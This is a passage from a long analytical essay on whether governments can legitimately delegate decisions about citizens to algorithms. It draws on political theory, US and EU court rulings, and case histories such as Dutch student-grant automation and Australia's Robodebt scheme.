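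The third step is the weakest in its strict form, mainly because it treats understanding a decision and contesting it as the same thing. People can contest a decision without knowing how it was reached. If the law states an income limit and someone has the power to correct the result, a family can bring payslips showing that its income is under the limit. Danaher's argument is much stronger against systems that apply no stated standard, because people can't produce evidence against a pattern they can't see.

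### What does the government owe citizens by way of explanation?

Officials and courts exercise power that a democratic legislature gave them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Legitimacy* (2022), Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari use a theory under which decisions made with this power are legitimate only if they serve the legislature's ends and rest on reasons that fit those ends and are accessible to the public. They call the requirement of public access "publicity". A machine-learning model decides by statistical association, which they think doesn't supply the right kind of reasons. They don't reject every use of such models, but they think much depends on whether the model replaces decisions that used to come with accessible reasons, and on whether the surrounding institutions still provide them.

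Their argument has more force for some tasks than for others. Suppose a model flags claims from households with irregular wages, and those claims turn out to contain more errors than average. The higher error rate is a reason to check those claims first, one that fits the legislature's purpose and that anyone can understand. But it is no reason to stop a particular family's payment, because belonging to a group that makes more errors doesn't show that this family made one.

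In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that computational systems create new power over people and intensify old forms of it. Anyone who governs through these systems must justify what the power is for, how they use it and why they are entitled to hold it. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to work out whether the use and the entitlement are justified, which they can do only if those in power can explain their decisions, including the tools behind them. Lazar argues that those in power owe this explanation to the whole political community as well as to anyone directly affected, such as a person who lost a benefit, so a government can't meet its duty by satisfying each claimant privately.

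The Oxford political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, agrees that governments must explain themselves but thinks the two most popular ways of doing so leave citizens dependent. One is the counterfactual explanation, which shows a person what would have changed the result, for example that they would have received a residence permit if they had had more money in the bank. Computer scientists like these explanations because they can produce them without opening up the model, and some scholars like them because they show people what to do next.

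Pamuk gives the example of a child-protection system that shows parents what would lower their risk score, such as quitting alcohol or moving to another home. They would have little choice but to comply, and no way to ask why moving should make a difference. Several changes might have reversed the result, but some of the best methods report only one, so whoever designs the method in effect chooses which part of the family's life has to change. This gives parents a way to keep their child but also gives the state more power over how they live. Their compliance also makes the model's predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

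Transparency is the other popular proposal. Nobody can read a large model directly, so engineers often build a simpler one that imitates it and report which inputs mattered most. The simpler model may be inaccurate, and citizens need an expert to interpret it. Officials often need one too, and Pamuk notes that they tend to hire the firms that develop such tools. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials were unusually open about a tool that scores the risk of child maltreatment, and published much of the data. Academic researchers then disagreed about whether the tool was biased, and no public body settled the question.

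Pamuk wants a "system-level justification", in which officials defend, in public and in ordinary language, why they set the system up, what goal they gave it, which errors they preferred to risk and how it affected different groups. She applies this to a US State Department policy, announced in March 2025, of using AI to search foreign students' social media posts for signs of support for terrorist groups and revoking the visas of those flagged. A counterfactual explanation would tell a student which phrase to delete, and other students would learn to keep quiet. A list of the phrases the system weighted heavily would raise suspicions without settling them. The public needs to know how the department defined support for terrorism, and how many innocent students it was prepared to expel to catch one sympathiser.

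She also uses the idea against Lazar, because she thinks an unfair system can meet his conditions. When school-leaving exams in the United Kingdom were cancelled because of the pandemic, the exam regulator used an algorithm to assign grades. By her account, a minister had authorised the algorithm, it followed rules and it broke no discrimination law, yet it was hardest on good students at large state schools. Protesters objected that it was unfair, which is a political complaint. After the government explained its choices, people could see who had made them, and the head of the regulator resigned.

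Pamuk is right that a list of variables can't tell citizens whether a system deserves their support. But her successful case involved almost 40% of a year group, backed by parents and newspapers. Chomanski's point about voters' incentives suggests that officials could defend a child-protection model with almost nobody paying attention. Pamuk accepts that her proposal needs an engaged public and working channels for punishing officials. A family fighting one decision also needs an account of what went wrong in its own case, which she puts less weight on. Laws that give individuals a right to an explanation serve that need, and a public defence of the whole system can't replace them.

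### Shortcuts past public debate

For Cristina Lafont, explaining a policy afterwards would come too late if citizens had no say in it. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019) she argues that people govern themselves only if they can, on reflection, endorse the laws they live under as at least reasonable. Some deference is unavoidable, and she accepts it where citizens can still question a decision and get it changed. She objects to blind deference, which expects citizens to follow other people's decisions without being able to question or change them. She finds it in proposals to let experts rule or to let a randomly chosen panel of citizens decide for everyone else. Cordelli's scheme would let randomly chosen citizens veto an agency's rules. This would worry Lafont if their verdict replaced wider debate, although she welcomes panels that help to start such debate.

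Her argument also applies to algorithms. Deferring to a model is like deferring to an expert, except that experts disagree in public and have known employers, while a model's score can pass for a neutral fact. Automation also removes small opportunities to take part. If sensors report every broken street lamp, residents have one less reason to contact the council and find out how it spends its money.

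A right to challenge an automated decision normally applies only after the state has chosen to automate, so it doesn't fully answer this concern. Official consultations can also leave that choice out. In February 2019 Britain's data-protection regulator helped to commission two citizens' juries, with 36 members in all, on how to balance an AI system's transparency against its performance. Their brief largely excluded the question of whether public bodies should use such systems at all.

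Taken strictly, Lafont's standard would rule out much of ordinary government. The political theorist Robert Goodin has replied that the degree of blind deference is what matters, and that some of it may be harmless. That seems right for decisions about street lamps, but it is harder to accept for a model that ranks families for investigation, when nobody has debated the judgment built into its weights about which parents deserve suspicion.

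### Good results and goals fixed in advance

Defenders of algorithms can answer that legitimacy comes partly from results. Chomanski argues this with a story about a queen who judges criminal trials. She makes mistakes and is a little harsher when she is hungry. A sage who never explains herself starts to advise her, and independent auditors find that the queen's verdicts improve. They then find that the sage does better alone, so the queen defers whenever the two disagree. If we welcome each improvement, he argues, we have accepted some loss of transparency in exchange for accuracy.

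Philosophers disagree about whether superior knowledge can justify authority. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) compares two views. David Estlund calls it a fallacy to infer from someone's superior knowledge that they have the right to be boss. Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On his account, people needn't understand the authority's reasoning as long as they can judge its record.

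Raz's condition makes good results a better defence in some fields than in others. Albanians could compare the price of a road before and after automation. A court can't easily compare records on bail, because nobody learns what the people it kept in jail would have done if released. The auditors in Chomanski's story know which defendants were guilty, but real auditors seldom do, and when they use a substitute such as rearrest, they measure police activity along with crime. Good results also meet only the part of Lazar's demand that concerns what power is for, and leave open who put the sage in power.

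Another reply is that public debate matters but can happen earlier. A legislature could debate a system's goals openly, write them into law and let the machine apply them, as legislatures already do with officials. This would answer much of Lafont's objection. However, legislators would have to debate details they usually leave to others, as a simple tender shows. Suppose one bid scores 90 out of 100 on price and 60 on quality, while a rival scores 70 on price and 85 on quality.

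| Weights in the law (invented figures) | Cheap bid | Better-built bid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 70%, quality 30% | 81 | 74.5 | Cheap bid |
| Price 50%, quality 50% | 75 | 77.5 | Better-built bid |

The cheap bid wins whenever price counts for more than about 56% of the score. If the law requires only "value for money", the engineer who enters the weights chooses between these bids. Legislators can set the weights themselves, which may be enough for roads or office chairs.

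Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, says in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* that liberal democracies depend on friction. Officials argue with their superiors, demand justification and delay decisions they oppose, and judges block executive orders. In the invented chain of delegation earlier, every departure from the voters' instructions counted as a fault, but Livermore thinks some departures protect people from hasty or tyrannical decisions, even when the instructions come from an elected legislature. He reserves the word "algocracy" for algorithms that support institutions where people can still push back. He calls a state without such resistance an "algoarchy", and having workers click "approve" wouldn't prevent one.

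On this view, political disagreement isn't a technical problem that a well-specified goal can solve, because people keep disagreeing after the vote, and about cases the legislature never imagined. Livermore finds Albania's plan fairly defensible, given the corruption there, but points out that a governing coalition could use apparently neutral criteria to lock in its own advantage. Local officials sometimes steer contracts to a newly arrived community to draw it into public life, or to build alliances that might one day challenge the people in power. Software that stops an official from hiring his cousin may also stop him from using contracts in these ways.

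Friction protects whoever is already inside the institution. Officials can use the same power to slow down a cruel deportation order or a desegregation order, and in Albanian procurement friction often meant bribes. Livermore says that some government functions must keep their "inefficient human character" but gives no general test for identifying them. His argument still counts against settling the goals only once. A legislature that revisits how the goals are weighted every few years, and hears from people whose cases the law didn't foresee, keeps the disagreement going in public, where voters can see who is obstructing what.

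### Would a perfect system leave an objection?

If a system made no mistakes and truthfully explained every decision in words the people affected could understand, Danaher's argument from opacity would no longer apply. The reasons would be public, as Beckman and his colleagues require. If a lawful authority had also installed the system for a purpose it could defend, Lazar would have few objections left.

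But "no mistakes" makes sense only for questions that have a right answer, such as whether a household earns less than the limit. How long a burglar should spend in prison has no right answer, or at least none that a machine could find in the data, because people disagree about what prison is for. A perfect system can apply a standard that citizens have chosen, but if it also chose the standard, there would be nothing to measure its accuracy against. Jürgen Habermas's test, in Rost's summary, is whether free and equal citizens produced the law by reasoning with one another. Laws produced by a program would fail that test even if they were excellent.

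Control of the system also matters. Philip Pettit, who defends the republican definition of freedom that Cordelli criticised, argues that an unchecked power to interfere takes away freedom even if nobody uses it. If a minister could secretly alter a benefits system, every claimant would be exposed to that minister, even if the system had never made a mistake. This is an objection to the minister's unchecked power, and a government could meet it by letting citizens see and contest every change.

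Livermore's objection would apply even to a perfect system, since such a system would carry out a cruel law as accurately as a fair one. If a legislature voted to cut off food aid to an unpopular minority, the software would identify every member overnight and correctly tell each of them why the payment had stopped. Some human officials would also comply, but others would lose the files, resign or call a newspaper, and a few families would keep their aid for another month while the opposition went to court.

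## What do constitutions and courts allow?

A court hearing that opposition's case would ask whether the law itself was constitutional, and the answer would be the same whether clerks or software had cut off the aid. Critics of delegation also want judges to ask whether a government may hand such decisions to software or a firm at all. American constitutional law has a doctrine on this, but judges have hardly ever used it to stop a delegation.

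### How much can Congress give away?

The US Constitution gives all federal lawmaking power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to delegate that power. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has applied the doctrine leniently. Congress may leave decisions to an agency if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle", which means it makes clear what policy the agency must pursue and where its authority ends. An instruction to set "fair and equitable" prices has been enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026). The Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's case comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

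In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a charge that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects from telephone companies to subsidise service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Congress set no rate and said only that the companies' contributions must be "sufficient". The non-profit Consumers' Research sued after the FCC set the charge at 25.2% of the companies' projected revenue for the first quarter of 2022.

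The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that "sufficient" sets a ceiling as well as a floor, because the FCC may not raise more than the programmes need, and that the statute says whom the programmes serve and which services qualify. She rejected the argument that a law raising money must contain a numerical limit. Under that rule, a statute would pass with a cap too high to constrain anyone but fail with tight limits written in words. Her point also applies to automated decisions, which often use numerical scores. A law that let an agency stop any payment with a fraud score above 80 would limit the agency very little unless it also said what the score had to measure.

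Courts applying the test look at what Congress told the agency, and hardly at how the agency then decides. A statute that grants a benefit to households below an income limit contains an intelligible principle, even if the agency replaces its officials with a machine-learning model. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the three dissenters, thought the Court was letting unelected bureaucrats make federal law and would have required Congress to set the rate itself. Even then, Congress could let an algorithm work out each company's bill.

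The doctrine is weakest in military matters, the original subject of civilian control. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote separately that it has even less force in national security and foreign affairs, where the president has constitutional powers of his own. Gorsuch conceded something similar. Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law* reports that the Court also passed up a chance to modify or replace the test when it declined to hear a refrigerant company's challenge to a 2020 environmental law.

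### Carter Coal and the private administrator

Congress has less freedom to delegate power to private parties than to public agencies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their miners set wages and hours for the whole industry by agreement. The justices called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because those making the rules often had business interests opposed to those of the people bound by them. Congress then amended the law so that boards of producers could only propose prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court accepted that version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). Under these rulings, private parties may propose rules as long as a government body makes the final decision.

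The FCC relies on a private adviser of this kind, a non-profit corporation called the Universal Service Administrative Company. Every quarter the corporation forecasts the fund's costs and adds up the telephone companies' revenue estimates, and those figures determine the charge. The FCC appoints the corporation's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures. Anyone who objects to an action by the corporation can ask the FCC to review it afresh. The corporation may not make policy, and it must ask the FCC for guidance when a rule is unclear.

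Consumers' Research objected that the FCC rubber-stamped the figures. Kagan answered that they could not take effect without the agency's approval, and that this approval was enough "regardless of how freely given". A low rate of corrections might mean that nobody is checking, but she reasoned that it might also mean that the two sides settle their differences informally beforehand, or that the job is too narrow to leave much to dispute.

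Lower courts disagree about how late a government agency can step in to supervise a private regulator. The Congressional Research Service describes a dispute over the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation that can investigate and fine people in the sport. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can reverse a penalty afterwards. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this "tail-end" review does not make the Authority subordinate to the FTC. Penalties take effect at once unless a judge or the FTC suspends them, and people under investigation may settle before any review begins. The Sixth Circuit found the oversight adequate, at least against a challenge to the whole statute, partly because the FTC could write a rule requiring the Authority to seek permission before it acts. Petitions from both cases were pending at the Supreme Court on 8 September 2026.

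If a federal agency let a vendor's system stop benefit payments and let families appeal afterwards, the arrangement would be much like the racing authority's, and the appeal would come too late under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning.

Critics of delegation, however, should not rely too heavily on the private nondelegation doctrine. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined the majority, questioned whether it is viable at all. She cited an article in which Volokh, the critic of Dorfman and Harel, calls the federal version a myth.

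### Can an agency supervise a model it cannot inspect?

The private nondelegation doctrine applies to people and organisations outside government, not to software, so a court would have to look at the vendor. A vendor that only sells a program for the agency to run could argue that it decides nothing and so has received no power. Yet if the agency cannot inspect the program, its officials may not be deciding much either. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that nondelegation and due process presuppose human decision-makers. It proposes treating some advanced AI systems as actors in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, though not as persons. The doctrine could then apply to those systems, but the vendor and the agency might also be able to blame them. Albania's Constitutional Court was more cautious. It classed Diella as an instrument, which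 leaves both the power and the responsibility with the officials who use it.

If a court compared a vendor and its benefits model to the FCC's administrator, it would find similar formal controls but weaker oversight in practice. The agency signed the contract, can end it, and can require an official's approval before any payment stops. But the FCC's administrator submits supporting documents, so FCC staff can redo its calculations, while an official who receives only a risk score has no calculations to check. The administrator must also refer unclear questions to the FCC, whereas a model will often score a household unlike any in its training data. Engineers can build a model to refer such cases to a person, but someone must then decide what counts as unclear.

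Kagan's innocent explanations for a low correction rate also become less plausible. Officials and engineers might discuss the model at length before its launch, but they would not discuss each family's score. The model's job is narrow only if it applies criteria that someone else has chosen. If officials approve 99% of its recommendations, the model may be excellent, or the officials may have no way to spot a bad one.

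An agency that cannot inspect a model's inner workings can still test its outputs. The essay *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) proposes that agencies not use a model's output when checking it would take as much effort as doing the work themselves. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule fits one precedent, but would struggle to check a claim that it fits all of them. For big jobs such as summarising public comments, the essay suggests running the model on past cases and comparing the results with the agency's own analysis. A benefits agency could do the same with old claims to learn how often the model errs, and for which families.

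That would be a sensible reading of the "authority and surveillance" that the Court required in 1940. But the essay does not present its principles as rules that judges could enforce. A court following Kagan's opinion also has little reason to require them, because an official's approval is enough, however casual.

### Which jobs belong to public employees?

Congress has tried to keep some work in government hands. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998 requires federal agencies to list the activities that contractors could perform. The list excludes inherently governmental functions, which the Act defines as those so closely related to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. In 2011 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget office, explained how to apply the definition in its Policy Letter 11-01. Its examples of inherently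 governmental functions included commanding troops and determining an agency's policy. For other work, the test was mainly how much discretion the contractor would have. A contractor could develop options or carry out a decision as long as it did not choose the overall course of action and an official could override it.

The category assumes that the work is done by a person with an identifiable employer. If an agency's own engineers build a model that decides disability claims, the limit on contracting out does not apply, because no contractor performs the function, even though no agency employee judges the claims. If the agency buys the model instead, it is buying a product, and the vendor's staff may never see a claimant's file. Someone exercised discretion months earlier, when choosing the training data and the cut-off score.

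The policy letter warned that a contractor's involvement could become so extensive that it pre-empted the officials' own decision. That description fits a persuasive risk score well. But the letter left agencies to judge when they had reached that point. Under the FAIR Act, businesses and employees' representatives can challenge an agency's list, but people who receive benefits have no such right.

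The Constitution's Appointments Clause might offer critics a better argument. According to the Congressional Research Service, people who hold a continuing position and exercise significant authority under federal law must normally be nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The purpose is to make them answerable to elected officials. If a model issued final decisions with nobody supervising it, a claimant could argue that no properly appointed officer had exercised the power. An agency could probably avoid the problem by having an appointed officer sign the decisions, though that officer might sign them without reading them.

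### Must officials do their own thinking?

Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies make rules, plausibly requires substantive human involvement. A signature may not be enough. An agency must consider the relevant evidence, respond to significant public comments and give its actual reasons. When it relies on a mathematical model, it must explain the assumptions and defend the method. A federal appeals court has insisted that the agency, not its computer, must bear "ultimate responsibility" for a policy.

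Ascher and Lewis test this reading on a plan from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. DOGE proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. It allotted a human reviewer 12 minutes for each proposal the AI produced, and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. They think an agency that worked like this would have abandoned its duty to deliberate.

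If they are right, Congress has set a stricter standard by statute than the Court found in the Constitution, because a rule that an official merely rubber-stamped could satisfy the nondelegation doctrine and still be unlawful. They call their argument provisional and concede that real agencies may keep people more closely involved. They work at Governing for Impact, a legal policy organisation that opposes such uses. The rules about comments apply when an agency writes a regulation, but most automated decisions concern one person's case. State agencies, which run many benefit programmes, follow their own procedural laws.

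Contractors add another problem. The Center for Progressive Reform points to SweetREX, an AI tool that two federal agencies have used in their regulatory work. Rulemaking law requires transparency, while procurement law favours quick commercial purchases, often made without thorough audits. An agency could therefore buy a tool lawfully and later be unable to explain a rule the tool helped to write.

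### Secret scores and due process

People who have lost money, a job or their liberty usually rely on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. It binds both state and federal governments.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two offences connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge mentioned his high risk scores when sentencing him to six years in prison, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose workings the developer kept secret. The court rejected the appeal, reasoning that Loomis could check the information used in the score, which came from public records and his own questionnaire answers, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

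The court did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must explain what else supports the sentence. Each report must include a warning to judges about the program's limits, including the secrecy of its weights and studies suggesting that it may rate minority offenders as riskier than they are. These conditions are hard to enforce because nobody can tell how much a score influenced a judge. A defendant who checks the inputs still cannot learn how the program weights them. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem in the case. Her colleagues had refused to let the developer file a brief.

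Teachers in Houston did better a year later, when a federal court let their procedural due process claim go to trial in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). Their school district rated them with software from a private firm, SAS, that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test scores. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that the district fired twelve teachers with little explanation. Experts who had seen the source code concluded that the teachers could not "meaningfully verify" their scores. The court noted that correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's, which gave the district a reason to leave errors alone. The judge wrote that if secret algorithms were incompatible with due process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy", while the firm could keep its trade secrets.

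The same judge rejected the teachers' broader claim that it was irrational to evaluate them with this software at all. On this view, a public employer may use a crude measure as long as the employee can contest the result.

The two courts faced similar secrecy but reached different results, mainly because Loomis could check the inputs to his score and his judge gave other reasons for the sentence in open court, while the teachers faced losing their jobs over a score they could not reproduce. Neither ruling settles the law for the country, since one came from a state's highest court and the other from a trial court.

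Benefit claimants have won on similar grounds. Katyal describes a 27-year-old West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a vendor began using a proprietary algorithm. She could no longer stay in her family home. A federal court agreed that the process was unfair, because the vendor did not disclose what factors the algorithm used or explain the result in her case.

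Claims of discrimination are harder to bring because American constitutional law generally requires proof of intent, and a model can disadvantage a minority without anyone intending it. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whom Katyal cites, concludes that constitutional norms only weakly constrain the problems of equality, due process and privacy that such systems create.

### Europe starts from a prohibition

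European Union law comes closer to regulating the delegation itself. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases where EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for public bodies. It allows a welfare office to automate refusals if a legislature has authorised this and provided safeguards for the people affected.

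In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice narrowed an apparent loophole in the word "solely", which was that an office could add a clerk to approve each score. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which would not reveal how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. European and American law differ here, since Kagan asked whether a public body had the power to refuse, while the Court of Justice asked how much the recipient relied on the score in practice. The European test suits opaque models better, though somebody has to prove the reliance.

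A later ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), dealt with explanations of automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not suffice. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which then weighs the interests on each side. The Court added that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. This is the counterfactual explanation that Pamuk criticises, so a government could obey the ruling and still leave citizens unable to judge whether its system is fair.

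France's Constitutional Council came nearest to addressing Locke's worry about rules that no legislature made. In June 2018 it reviewed a law letting public bodies make individual decisions entirely by algorithm. The Council upheld the law, partly because it required the body to explain its decision on request and did not let the algorithm decide appeals. But the Council ruled that an administration may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's control and approval, or on one whose principles the administration cannot disclose. A model that keeps learning from each new claim would fail this test. One that an agency trains once, freezes and approves might pass, provided officials can explain in detail how it treated the person concerned. That would be difficult for many machine-learning models.

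In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the Dutch legislation governing SyRI, a fraud-detection system, violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. SyRI combined government data on matters such as tax, benefits and housing to flag people who might be committing fraud, and officials used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. The government refused to disclose the risk model, saying that fraudsters would adapt to it. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But they found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and privacy, because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked or whether it discriminated.

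The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anyone sues. It has banned some practices since 2 February 2025, including certain kinds of social scoring and using profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime. It classes many other public uses as high-risk, such as deciding who is eligible for benefits. A public body that uses such a system must first assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the use and assign competent people to oversee it. People affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

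As passed in 2024, the Act applied most of these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to sixteen months, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, for uses such as benefit decisions. The Act gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems they already use into compliance.

### Could AI systems contain their own judicial review?

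Lawsuits come after the damage, and many people never learn that an algorithm affected them. Katyal therefore proposes building something like judicial review into the design of AI systems. She starts from a footnote in a 1938 case, *United States v. Carolene Products*, in which the Supreme Court said that judges should normally defer to legislatures but look harder at laws aimed at "discrete and insular minorities". The legal scholar John Hart Ely developed this into a theory in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), arguing that courts should step in when the political process shuts people out or systematically ignores them.

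Katyal sees the same failure in models trained on data that reflects past prejudice or barely includes minorities. She wants reviewers to be institutionally separate from the system that decides, and she proposes independent, court-like bodies for cases where lawsuits are too difficult.

The analogy fits training data rather well, but it fits some victims badly. The minorities in Carolene already saw themselves as groups. A model may single out people with irregular wages who moved house twice last year, and these people are not organised and don't know they share a problem. A judge hearing one claim could not identify them, but a reviewer with access to all the cases could, which is a good reason for Katyal's separate body.

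Katyal's example of separation is less convincing. The GDPR requires an impact assessment before risky data processing, and she describes the "controller" who carries it out as separate from the organisation that processes the data, like a judge. But the controller is the body that decides why and how to use the data, and it often processes the data too. A welfare office that assesses its own fraud model is therefore reviewing itself. Judicial review works because judges do not depend on the officials they judge and can overturn their actions. A second program that checks the first could catch errors, but it would not provide independent review if the same vendor supplied both or the agency could switch the checker off. Her proposal is strongest where it comes closest to creating an ordinary tribunal with technical staff.

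### Do courts police delegation or procedure?

Constitutions and courts set mainly procedural limits. In the settlement that ended the Houston case, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over their ratings while the ratings remained unverifiable. It could resume algorithmic dismissals once teachers could check their ratings. The Hague court likewise left the Dutch government free to try again with a more transparent law.

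The rules that do address delegation can usually be satisfied or lifted by a formal step. *Carter Coal* forbids private government, but an agency can comply by keeping a veto. Article 22 contains a prohibition that a legislature can lift. The French rule is the strictest, but it still lets an algorithm change its own rules if officials approve each change.

Judges have a respectable reason for holding back. A court that declared a public task off limits to machines, whatever the legislature had decided, would be taking a political choice away from elected officials. Critics of delegation would find that hard to welcome, since they also object to unelected decision-makers. Courts can also decide only the cases brought to them, and the slow loss of expertise that worries Cordelli builds up over hundreds of contracts and rarely gives any one person grounds to sue.

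So the critics are about half right that courts do not make up for the loss. A teacher who can see and dispute her score has recovered the power to question a decision, which is a large part of what she had lost. Courts do not restore the power to authorise decisions in the same way. Most of them would probably accept a system that cut people's benefits if a legislature had openly approved it, each cut was explained accurately, and people could appeal to a person. A citizen who still believed that no machine should make that decision would have to persuade other voters.

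## What happened when governments automated decisions about citizens?

Those other voters would have a long record to consider, because by the 1980s some governments were letting computers decide individual cases. The record is a test of the argument's second premise, that handing over binding decisions weakens the public's power to authorise, question and remove the people who make them.

### From the counter to the design office

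Dutch officials who awarded student grants once had a lot of freedom. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces what happened to this freedom as computers arrived.

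At first the computers stored files and printed letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call the result a "system-level bureaucracy", in which staff maintain the system and answer questions but no longer handle routine cases.

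The designers, lawyers and IT staff who turn a statute into code still have to interpret its vague terms, and their interpretation then applies to every student at once. An administrative court later rejected their interpretation of the rules on travel expenses.

Bovens and Zouridis saw benefits in this as well as losses. Software can't take into account what an official might notice through the window, such as who came by car, and they cite research finding that decisions became legally sounder when expert systems fully supported them. But they worried that the usual safeguards, such as a superior's signature or an appeal, had developed around officials who decide one case at a time. They asked who checks the systems' designers and to whom those designers answer. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) later extended the account to organisations that use data science. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability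 When Governments Deploy AI?*, applies much the same argument to AI systems that set their own intermediate goals, though his main example is an imaginary city.

### How a cut-off makes policy

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 (2%) are fraudulent and 98,000 are honest. The agency's model scores each claim, and someone has to decide how high a score must be to trigger action.

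| Setting (invented figures) | Frauds caught | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: catches 80% of fraud, flags 5% of honest claims | 1,600 | 4,900 | about 25% |
| Stricter: catches 60% of fraud, flags 1% of honest claims | 1,200 | 980 | about 55% |

The looser setting catches 400 more frauds but flags 3,920 more honest people, nearly ten for each extra fraud caught. It is the better choice only if missing a fraud is at least about ten times as bad as flagging an honest claimant. Overall accuracy can't show which setting is better, because a system that flagged nobody would get 98% of claims right while catching no fraud. The stricter setting gets 98.2% right and the looser one 94.7%.

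The answer also depends on what happens when someone is flagged. Making ten needless phone calls to catch one more fraud may be acceptable, but wrongly stopping ten payments probably isn't. Unless the law fixes the cut-off, whoever sets it makes that choice. This might be a manager, an engineer or a vendor whose default setting nobody changed.

Designers also make policy when they choose what a model should predict. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, discuss a tool in Santa Clara County, California, that predicts which homeless people will cost public services most over the next year, so that the county can house them first. High cost may indicate high need, but the tool could pass over young people who cost little now but will suffer for longer. Levy and her colleagues see an advantage in having to write the goal down, because critics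 then have a specific goal to challenge.

### Robodebt

From 2015, under the Robodebt scheme, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income welfare recipients had declared with tax office records. Welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the records showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. If the figures differed and the recipient didn't explain why, the department divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights.

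For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half (the figures are invented). Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$500 for every fortnight, including the thirteen in which she earned nothing, so she can appear to owe money when she doesn't.

According to the royal commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff before automation reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and contacted employers when they needed to. In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. It left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. Recipients had to prove what they had earned as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017, averaging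 had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Officials had known about the legal problem from the start. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The March 2015 cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

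Several bodies then had a chance to stop the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, accepted the departments' misleading account and reported that the system followed the law. Ministers quoted that report against their critics for years. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside individual debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department handled each case separately and kept averaging. This was easier to do because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. In 2018 a law firm wrote in draft advice that the practice was unlawful, and the department that had commissioned the advice left it as a draft.

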